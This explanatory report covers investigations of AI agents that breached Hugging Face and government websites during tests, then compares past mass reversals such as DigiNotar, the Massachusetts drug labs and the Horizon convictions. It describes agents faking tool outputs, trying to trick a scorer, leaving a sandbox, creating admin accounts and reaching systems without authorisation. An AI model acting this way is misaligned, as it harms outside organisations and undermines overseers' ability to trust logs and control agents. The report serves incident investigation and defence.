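In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made a tool call show an output it had not produced. Wijk and colleagues found only small and obvious tests of this kind, but they could not rule out having missed more careful ones. Investigators therefore have to check transcripts against outside records, such as Hugging Face's platform logs, to establish what an agent did.

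OpenAI reports that none of the manipulation attempts it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. The two findings may be compatible, since a log can accurately record a false output.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues had to rely on AI readers. The investigators used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, or about $300 per transcript. The readers produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a graph, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, a reader did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively.

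The readers ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models involved in the attack, which accounted for about 5% of the agents. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied in its analysis, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had. Hugging Face avoided this problem by using another developer's model, although it chose that model for other reasons. An operator that suspects its controller's model should probably not use the same model to review the evidence.

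OpenAI could remove non-public information from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a report by outside investigators, and suggested changes to its wording and emphasis. The investigators say that, except where they note it, the redactions hid nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit they worried that harsh treatment might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and say this affected their judgement calls in drafting. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where they posted the report, criticised OpenAI for its restrictive terms and wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates accidents.

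### What each party could see

| Investigator | Main records | Period | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Agents' action logs from an outside sandbox, its own platform logs | 9 to 13 July | Who was running the agents, until 20 July |
| OpenAI | Transcripts with reasoning, security logs, past training runs | 20 April to late July | Damage inside other organisations, which it learned about partly from them |
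| Wijk and colleagues | A copy of the message board, about 1,300 transcripts, conversations with nine researchers | Mostly 7 to 13 July | Earlier events, and any data OpenAI did not supply |

The accounts are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later account, and the outside investigators worked from data that OpenAI selected.

They also differ on why the agents attacked. Hugging Face's investigators believed the agents were looking for test materials and solutions, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation. Wijk and colleagues, who traced the agents' reasoning and messages, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it. The motive affects where investigators look next. If the agents wanted solutions, the most likely targets are other sites that host them. If they wanted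 to trick the scorer, investigators also need to check OpenAI's own test results and scoring systems.

An agent may also have achieved less than its log suggests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists invented log artefacts and repeated actions among the signs of an AI-driven attack. A count such as 17,600 actions is therefore a poor measure of damage, and investigators have to establish what each action changed.

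### What the companies revoked, rebuilt and could not undo

Hugging Face closed the flaws that the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials the agents had reached. It then began replacing other credentials as a precaution. Under the reversal threshold, even a small chance of theft justifies this, because replacing a credential usually takes little effort compared with the harm of leaving a stolen one in use.

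The company also checked the software it publishes, because other organisations download it and a tampered package could have spread the damage to them. It found the software clean. According to a later account, summarised in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared to be connected with the tests.

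Some effects were easy to reverse. The agents changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed without a merge and the altered code never reached the live service. The agents had also downloaded four private code repositories, and nothing could make their contents secret again.

OpenAI had more to clean up in its own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories used for messages. OpenAI also began rebuilding the affected cluster, database and storage. It saved copies of the files in the outside account when it removed them, in line with the usual advice to preserve evidence first.

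Ending a run may not contain a compromise if the agents have left behind something that a later run can use. On 13 July, agents stole a key that could create administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found the key material that the earlier agents had left in the server's storage and regained administrator access.

OpenAI also had to trace the later effects. Agents had replaced trusted software in an internal store with their own version, and any test that loaded it would have run their code. In a dependency check like those in the recovery experiments, OpenAI searched for evidence that another workload had used the agents' version and found none.

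OpenAI took a broader approach with the main model. By 23 July, it had shut down the workloads that used this family of models and locked away the weights. It found one more version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also stopped training and using models derived from the main one, although it had not shown that each of them behaved badly. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the model had influenced OpenAI's products indirectly, for instance by generating training data.

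### Searching older runs for other incidents

OpenAI first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that OpenAI later attributed it to models using unacceptable strategies on hard tasks. That changed the scope of the search, because the same tendency could have affected organisations unconnected to ExploitGym.

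By 25 September, OpenAI had notified dozens of organisations, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. OpenAI sends the notices while the review is still under way. The cases include agents that bypassed access controls or used exposed credentials, and what OpenAI calls "agent spam", where agents post material on other people's websites and the owners have to clean it up.

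OpenAI expects the review to take months. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that its chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed this to the amount of data in the activity logs and the time needed to work with each affected organisation. He said the company was ranking cases by severity. Most of the activity it had reviewed so far was ordinary research, such as looking up public information. The reviewers therefore face the base-rate problem of finding a few harmful sessions among many harmless ones.

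Outsiders found some of the incidents. WBOI's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) describes how Transluce, a research lab, investigated using data on the open web. Transluce concluded that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to break into a US Department of Education website. The department reviewed its systems and found no evidence of any effect. Transluce also found activity aimed at other federal and state agencies, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI.

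In one confirmed case, reported by Metz and colleagues, an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to an Australian government website for health statistics on 18 June. OpenAI acknowledged this about three months later, in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that the breach did not appear to have exposed Australians' personal information.

The security firm Asymmetric Security then investigated activity against Australian government sites and other targets between March and September. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues had 48 hours and used only public data (*Rogue Agents Investigation*, 2026). Their evidence included web archives, reports from a public service that scans websites, and a saved copy of a wiki page where an agent had asked others for help. Many of these records were dated, so the team could place individual requests on particular days in June.

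The team found that agents had reached several non-public test versions of websites, including one at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. As far as the team knew, the data the agents obtained there was public anyway. The team also found attempts to reach other targets, such as the Department of Education, but could not confirm that any had succeeded.

In some places, the agents' methods had erased records or made them inaccessible. Majid and colleagues concluded that public data alone could not rule out access to sensitive information. A website's owner may be able to settle the question from its server logs, and OpenAI may be able to settle it from the agents' transcripts. If both have deleted their records, it may be impossible to find out.

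Cleaning up can destroy evidence too. An administrator of the wiki had deleted the agent's page, and the team could read it only because another site had kept a copy.

Other developers had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. In September, Reuters reported a fourth incident. Wijk and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute report on unsanctioned behaviour during the institute's own cyber tests as evidence that other companies' agents have improvised message boards.

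The total number of incidents is in dispute. On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had made only 27 of these incidents public. No court has tested these claims, and the figure does not mean that 80 attacks succeeded. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which summarises a Fortune article of 16 October, reports more than 100 incidents across the leading laboratories.

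The complaint also describes an incident on 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security. An agent allegedly left its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The complaint says OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. On the busiest day of the Hugging Face intrusion, investigators recovered an average of about 320 actions an hour. At that rate, a two-hour delay can add hundreds of actions to a review. Operators should record both when they detected the problem and when they stopped the agent.

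### Intruders in deployed AI products

Outsiders have also compromised AI products that customers were already using. One was Drift, an AI chat product sold by Salesloft. Drift held access tokens for its customers' accounts with other services, including Salesforce, where many companies keep customer records. In August 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that an intruder had used stolen Drift tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August.

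Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August. About a week later, Google found that the intruder had also used a token for another service and advised customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised. Mandiant, which Salesloft had hired, then moved the date of entry back by months when it found that the intruder had been in Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company stores its code, between March and June.

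The intruder entered Salesloft's systems in March, but the known theft of customer data began in August, so a customer that dated the compromise from March would review five extra months of records. A customer that checked only its Salesforce account might miss stolen tokens for other services. The intruder used the tokens directly, so Drift's chat records were little help, and customers had to search the logs of Salesforce and the other connected services. The intruder deleted some of its query jobs in Salesforce, but Google reported that the logs were unaffected.

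The period of compromise was easier to date for Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. In July 2025, an intruder added a malicious instruction to the code of its extension for a popular programming editor, telling the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered code a few days later, on 17 July, as version 1.84.0.

Amazon revoked and replaced the credentials involved, removed the code, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. Only customers who had installed 1.84.0 could have received the instruction, so each customer could check for exposure by version number. Amazon said that an error in the malicious code had kept it from running, so customers needed to update the extension but had no deleted files to restore.

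## What institutions did when they had to reopen past decisions

In the incidents at OpenAI, Hugging Face, Salesloft and Amazon, the companies replaced keys and rebuilt machines, but none had to reopen thousands of decisions about other people. Institutions that relied on sources other than AI have had to. A Dutch issuer of website certificates, two drug laboratories in Massachusetts and the British Post Office all produced large numbers of outputs that nobody could trust, and somebody had to decide which to cancel.

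### DigiNotar and its certificates

DigiNotar issued digital certificates, signed files that let a browser check that it has reached the real google.com. Browsers accept certificates from any issuer on a built-in list, so a false one from DigiNotar would work almost anywhere. The company also issued certificates for legally binding signatures and for Dutch government services.

According to *Black Tulip*, the security firm Fox-IT's report on the case (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the intruder entered DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network with the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, after repairing a routine check that compared the certificates it had issued with its office records. It revoked the ones it could find, in three rounds, and by the end of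 July believed it had dealt with the problem.

DigiNotar had missed a certificate for google.com. In August, somebody used it to intercept traffic from about 300,000 internet addresses, almost all in Iran. The certificate came to light on 28 August, when a Gmail user posted a question about a browser warning. On DigiNotar's servers, the only record of its serial number was in a deleted database file.

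Fox-IT eventually counted 531 false certificates in the logs, but it could not find 198 of them and so lacked their serial numbers, which an issuer needs to revoke a certificate. It also found 236 serial numbers that matched no known certificate. The logs were on the servers that the intruder controlled, and somebody had tampered with the logs. Log entries were therefore useful evidence that false certificates had been issued, but a log without such entries could not rule them out.

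On 1 September, DigiNotar took Fox-IT's advice and stopped trying to list the bad certificates. Browsers can check with an issuer whether a certificate is still valid, and until then DigiNotar's server had returned "good" for any serial number it didn't recognise. It now returned "revoked" for any number that wasn't in the company's records. This disabled unknown false certificates without anyone having to find them, at least for browsers that checked. The company with the paying agent could similarly ask its bank to hold any transfer to an account that the supplier had not confirmed.

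Even this list had a weakness, because the software might have let the intruder issue a certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. A certificate dated 2010 could have been forged in July 2011, so knowing the date of the break-in no longer helped to separate good certificates from bad. Hoogstraaten and colleagues concluded that nobody could rely on any certificate from the affected servers. The servers' databases contained about 124,000 certificates, including expired ones, and the known false ones amounted to less than half a percent of that number.

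The one exception was the server that signed retail payment certificates. The intruder had compromised it too, but DigiNotar said that the smartcard needed to activate its signing keys had been in a vault throughout the intrusion. The intruder couldn't have signed anything with inactive keys, so the card's location narrowed the scope, which the logs couldn't do.

The Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September. Many holders of sound certificates, such as notaries and government bodies, still depended on them. The government and signature certificates were therefore not revoked until 28 September, and most of the others not until 1 November. The Dutch tax administration kept using its certificates after that, with extra security measures.

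### The invalidity date and trusted timestamps

When an issuer revokes a certificate, it publishes the certificate's serial number and the revocation date. The problem often began earlier, so X.509, the standard format for certificates, lets the issuer add an "invalidity date". This is the date the certificate's private key is known or suspected to have been compromised, or the certificate to have otherwise become invalid.

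Suppose a thief steals a notary's signing key on 1 July and the issuer revokes the certificate on 19 July, giving 1 July as the invalidity date. A contract signed on 10 July is suspect, although the certificate was still officially valid that day. A contract signed in May can stand if someone can show it was signed then. The date written in the document isn't enough, because a thief with the key can write any date.

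A trusted timestamp solves this problem. When the notary signs, her software sends a hash of the signature to a separate timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. The service doesn't need to see the contract. Anyone can later compare the timestamp with the invalidity date, and the thief can't get a May timestamp for something he signs in July. The method fails if the thief also controls the timestamping service, or if the issuer sets the invalidity date too late.

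Independent timestamps would have shown which DigiNotar certificates existed before 17 June, so those certificates could have remained valid. Digests of an AI controller's log serve the same purpose when the operator sends them to another organisation.

### Annie Dookhan and the burden of coming forward

The suspect period was easier to date in Massachusetts, but the people affected were much harder to find. Annie Dookhan worked as a chemist at the state's Hinton drug laboratory from November 2003, and prosecutors used her signed certificates to show that a substance was an illegal drug. According to the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Bridgeman v. District Attorney for the Suffolk District* (2017), she confessed in August 2012 to "dry labbing", or testing a few samples from a group that looked alike and reporting results for all of them. She had also turned some negative samples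 into positive ones. She had worked on samples in more than 40,000 cases, partly because she reported results much faster than her colleagues.

Dookhan said she had been dry labbing for two to three years, but she acknowledged that she might not be able to tell which samples she had tested properly. In 2014, the court ruled that a defendant could treat serious government misconduct as proven if she had signed the certificate in the case. It did not base the period covered on her confession. The court later excluded people who had pleaded guilty before she signed, because her certificate could not have influenced their pleas. An investigator would exclude a payment on the same ground if the agent made the payment before reading the poisoned document.

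Defendants who had pleaded guilty still had to show that they would probably have gone to trial if they had known about Dookhan's misconduct. Each had to hear about the problem, find a lawyer and file a motion. In 2016, prosecutors listed 20,544 people in 24,577 cases, and a contractor mailed 20,916 letters. The post office returned 5,767 of them. The envelope carried the name of a claims company, and the letter did not mention the right to a free lawyer. The Spanish version described overturning a conviction with a word used for moving out of a building. By late October, defendants had filed 20 motions.

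The prosecutors took the low response as a sign that most people didn't want to reopen "a closed chapter in their lives". The court doubted this, given the state of the letter. The paying company could make the same mistake if it asked its suppliers to report missing payments and treated silence as confirmation that they had been paid.

### Individual review or dismissal in bulk

The defendants' lawyers asked the court to throw out all the convictions at once. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Bridgeman Petitioners and CPCS Reply Brief* (2016) argued that the state had caused the problem and that prosecutors were passing the burden to its victims while calling it a chance for "self-determination". In *Bridgeman, et al. v. District Attorney*, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers asked the court to presume that the fraud had harmed every defendant and to bar prosecutors from rebutting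 this. The association said this would save the courts' time and deter misconduct.

Justice Hines agreed with them in her dissent. More than five years had passed since the first allegations, and during that time people could be deported or lose their housing, jobs or student aid because of a drug conviction. She thought public safety was a weak reason to keep the convictions, because most of the defendants had already served their sentences. According to an American Civil Liberties Union analysis, about 62% of the convictions were for possession alone.

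Prosecutors wanted to review each case. The Suffolk County District Attorney (2017), Daniel Conley, said that prosecutors were best placed to judge whether a case was still viable, and that they would consider the evidence, the witnesses and how serious the case was for public safety.

The majority of the court also favoured individual review. A fair trial was still possible in many cases, since the state could retest the drugs or use other evidence. Defendants who had already won new trials and been convicted again could fairly complain if people who had never come forward got a complete dismissal. Overturning every conviction but allowing new trials would put some people through retrials they had never asked for.

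The court did change the procedure. It gave prosecutors 90 days to review their lists. For every conviction they wanted to keep, they had to certify that they could prove what the substance was without relying on Dookhan. They also had to pay for new letters to the remaining defendants, and if the state could not find enough lawyers for those who wanted one, a judge could dismiss their cases. The court cited a precedent in New Jersey, where a police officer had falsified a breath test. Courts there had asked what evidence remained without him, and one reversed 151 drunk-driving convictions.

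Justice Hines predicted that the plan would fail, because prosecutors had always been free to drop these cases and 90 days was too short. The court had refused to dismiss the cases in bulk, but in April 2017 it announced the dismissal of 21,587 cases, almost nine-tenths of the number on the prosecutors' lists (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 2017).

The likely reason is that the court had changed the default. Before 2017, a conviction stood unless the defendant acted, but afterwards a prosecutor had to work to keep it, which was seldom worth the trouble for an old possession case with the sentence already served. The figure therefore doesn't show that nine-tenths of the convictions were wrong, and many of the samples were probably drugs, as Dookhan had reported.

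### Sonja Farak and the moving start date

At the state's smaller laboratory in Amherst, people disagreed about when the misconduct began and whose tests it had affected. Sonja Farak worked there as a chemist from August 2004 until January 2013, when a colleague noticed two samples were missing. Farak had been taking drugs from the laboratory for her own use. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court described these events in its 2018 decision in a case brought by the state's public defence agency.

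| Who set the date | When the misconduct began | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Kinder, after hearings in 2013 | July 2012 | What the attorney general's office told him |
| Luke Ryan, a defence lawyer, in 2014 | 2011 or earlier | Records of Farak's treatment for addiction, found in her car |
| Judge Carey, in 2017 | 2004 | Farak's testimony to a grand jury, the treatment records and a six-day hearing |
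| The Supreme Judicial Court, in 2018 | 2004 for one drug, 2009 for the rest | Judge Carey's findings |

The attorney general's office had the treatment records within weeks of Farak's arrest. It had assumed that her misconduct began around July 2012, about six months before the arrest. One of its lawyers told Judge Kinder that the office had handed over everything in the investigator's file, though she had not read the file. Kinder relied on the July 2012 date to reject challenges from defendants who had pleaded guilty before that summer. Ryan found the records more than a year later, after he had been refused access to the evidence several times.

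Farak first took from the laboratory's methamphetamine standard, a reference supply of the drug that chemists use in testing. By early 2009 she had nearly used it up, and she added water to hide the loss. She then took from other standards and from samples sent in by the police. She replaced stolen cocaine with substances such as soap and candle wax, and changed the weights recorded on the computer. By her own account, she started taking from her colleagues' samples too in the summer of 2012.

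Prosecutors agreed to dismiss more than 8,000 cases in which Farak had signed the certificate, but wanted to keep her colleagues' cases. The attorney general proposed offering a review to everyone whose sample the laboratory had tested since June 2012. The defendants' lawyers wanted every drug conviction dismissed if it was based on a test the laboratory did during her almost nine years there.

The court chose different periods for different drugs. It dismissed all methamphetamine convictions from Farak's time at the laboratory, because she had been consuming the laboratory's reference supply of the drug from the start. For other drugs, it dismissed every conviction based on a test from 1 January 2009 onwards, whichever chemist had signed the certificate, because she began stealing from samples and tampering widely that year.

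Investigators of an AI controller can divide the period they review in the same way. If a false note about one supplier entered the agent's memory on day 10, and an intruder gained control of the whole memory on day 40, they can review that supplier's payments from day 10 and all suppliers' payments from day 40.

The 2009 rule probably cancelled many sound convictions, because Judge Carey had found no reason to doubt the other chemists' results. But two lawyers in the attorney general's office had deliberately hidden evidence and misled a court, and the Supreme Judicial Court held that no milder remedy was enough. In the Dookhan case, where it had not blamed prosecutors, the court had left them a chance to keep convictions. An operator that conceals signs that a compromise began earlier may likewise lose the benefit of the doubt when it later asks for decisions to stand.

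### The Post Office Horizon convictions

The United Kingdom relied less on individual review. Horizon, the Post Office's computer system for branch accounts, reported shortfalls that did not exist, and courts convicted branch operators and staff of theft, fraud and similar offences. In 2019, the High Court found that the system had been unreliable. Five years later, courts had overturned fewer than 100 of the convictions, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little to salvage damaged reputations*.

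Parliament then passed the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, which overturned hundreds of convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 24 May 2024. It covers certain types of offence connected with Post Office business, if the Post Office or a listed public prosecutor brought the case. Nobody has to show that a fault in Horizon caused a particular shortfall. The law treats each conviction as if a court had overturned it on appeal.

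The alleged offence must fall between 23 September 1996 and 31 December 2018. The official notes, *Commentary on provisions of Act*, explain that the Post Office began installing a pilot version of Horizon in its branches on the first date and had finished installing the current version by the second. Parliament thus based these dates on records of when the software was in use, so it didn't have to establish when Horizon first produced a false shortfall, which might have taken years.

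Solicitors Journal called Parliament's direct overturning of criminal convictions an unprecedented constitutional shift, since deciding guilt is the courts' job. The Act clears people by date and type of offence, so it also clears anyone who meets those criteria but did steal. Parliament accepted this risk in return for speed, even though each person cleared can claim at least £600,000 in compensation.

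Others objected that the Act left people out. In *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act becomes law*, the website Post Office Scandal called it arbitrary to exclude Scotland, where Horizon had been just as unreliable. The *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences (Scotland) Act 2024* soon extended the remedy to Scotland. It used the same dates and came into force on 14 June. But the first Act also excludes convictions that the Court of Appeal had already considered, so someone who had appealed early and lost kept a conviction that the Act would have removed if they had never appealed.

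### Burden of proof, window and harm to others

| Case | Who had to prove something | Whether the window could be closed | Harm that reversal did to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | At first, whoever wanted a certificate revoked; later, a certificate had to be in the company's records | No, because the intruder could have backdated certificates | Holders of sound certificates had to replace them |
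| Dookhan | At first, the defendant; from 2017, the prosecutor who wanted to keep a conviction | Yes, using her signature and the date of the plea | The public lost some sound convictions, mostly with sentences already served |
| Farak | Nobody, once the court had defined the groups | Yes, but only after five years of dispute | The public lost sound convictions based on other chemists' tests |
| Horizon | Nobody, if the conviction met the Act's conditions | Yes, using the dates when the software was in use | Taxpayers pay compensation, possibly to some who were guilty |

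In Massachusetts and the United Kingdom, the authorities set the limits of the suspect period using facts that the unreliable source had not supplied or that nobody disputed, such as employment dates and installation dates. These periods were long, but nobody had to argue about individual cases near the start or end. DigiNotar had a more exact date for its break-in than either of them had, but couldn't use it because its certificates carried no dates from an independent source.

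The bulk reversals in Massachusetts and the United Kingdom also helped only people whom the state had wronged or might have wronged. Nobody reopened cases that had ended in a defendant's favour. A benefits office could follow this pattern by paying everyone its compromised system had refused, where the law allows, while reviewing the grants one at a time. It would pay some people who weren't entitled to the money, but it would not take income away from anyone by mistake. Under the reversal threshold, even fairly weak evidence justifies reversing a refusal, because doing so wrongly does little harm.

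The paying company cannot safely reverse every suspect payment, because clawing back money from an honest supplier harms that supplier, just as the withdrawal of trust in DigiNotar harmed its honest customers. Bulk reversal suits the company only for groups of payments that are nearly all bad, such as those sent to an account that the supplier says is not its own.

### Where the comparison with an AI controller fails

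An AI controller can build up a backlog far more quickly than Dookhan did. She took more than seven years to work on 40,000 cases, and the paying agent would make 40,000 decisions in 80 days. But the agent's records may be searchable, whereas Massachusetts had to work out from court and laboratory data which convictions involved Dookhan.

The timing of the harm also differs. A drug conviction still limits where people can live and work many years later, so a dismissal in 2017 helped somebody convicted in 2005. A thief can empty a bank account in a day, so the paying company can't wait to establish when the compromise began before it acts. DigiNotar is a closer comparison. The Google certificate it missed did nearly all its damage between the day the company thought it had contained the intrusion and the day a stranger reported the problem.

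The largest difference is that an operator can often run an AI controller's decision again. Massachusetts could retest a drug sample if the laboratory still had it, but this took a chemist's time, and the result then went to a prosecutor, a defence lawyer and perhaps a judge. Nobody can check a certificate this way, because the question is whether its real owner asked for it. The paying company could give all 30,000 saved invoices to a sound model in a few hours and send only the differences to its staff. The Massachusetts defendants' main practical argument for bulk dismissal was that individual review would take years, and that argument is much weaker when decisions can be re-run this quickly.

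Re-running a decision can mislead investigators if its inputs were tampered with, as when a payment decision is re-run on a poisoned supplier record. Similarly, a chemist who retested one of Farak's samples might find only soap and wrongly conclude that it had never been cocaine. Operators that didn't save the inputs can't re-run anything, which leaves them in the same position as the Massachusetts courts.

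A decision may also need to be reopened when its result was correct. Defendants in Dookhan's cases could challenge their convictions even if the substance was cocaine, because they had pleaded guilty without knowing that the evidence was unreliable. A supplier who was paid the right amount has no complaint, but a person denied a benefit by a compromised system may have a legal right to a proper decision and an explanation of what went wrong, even if a sound system would also have denied the claim.
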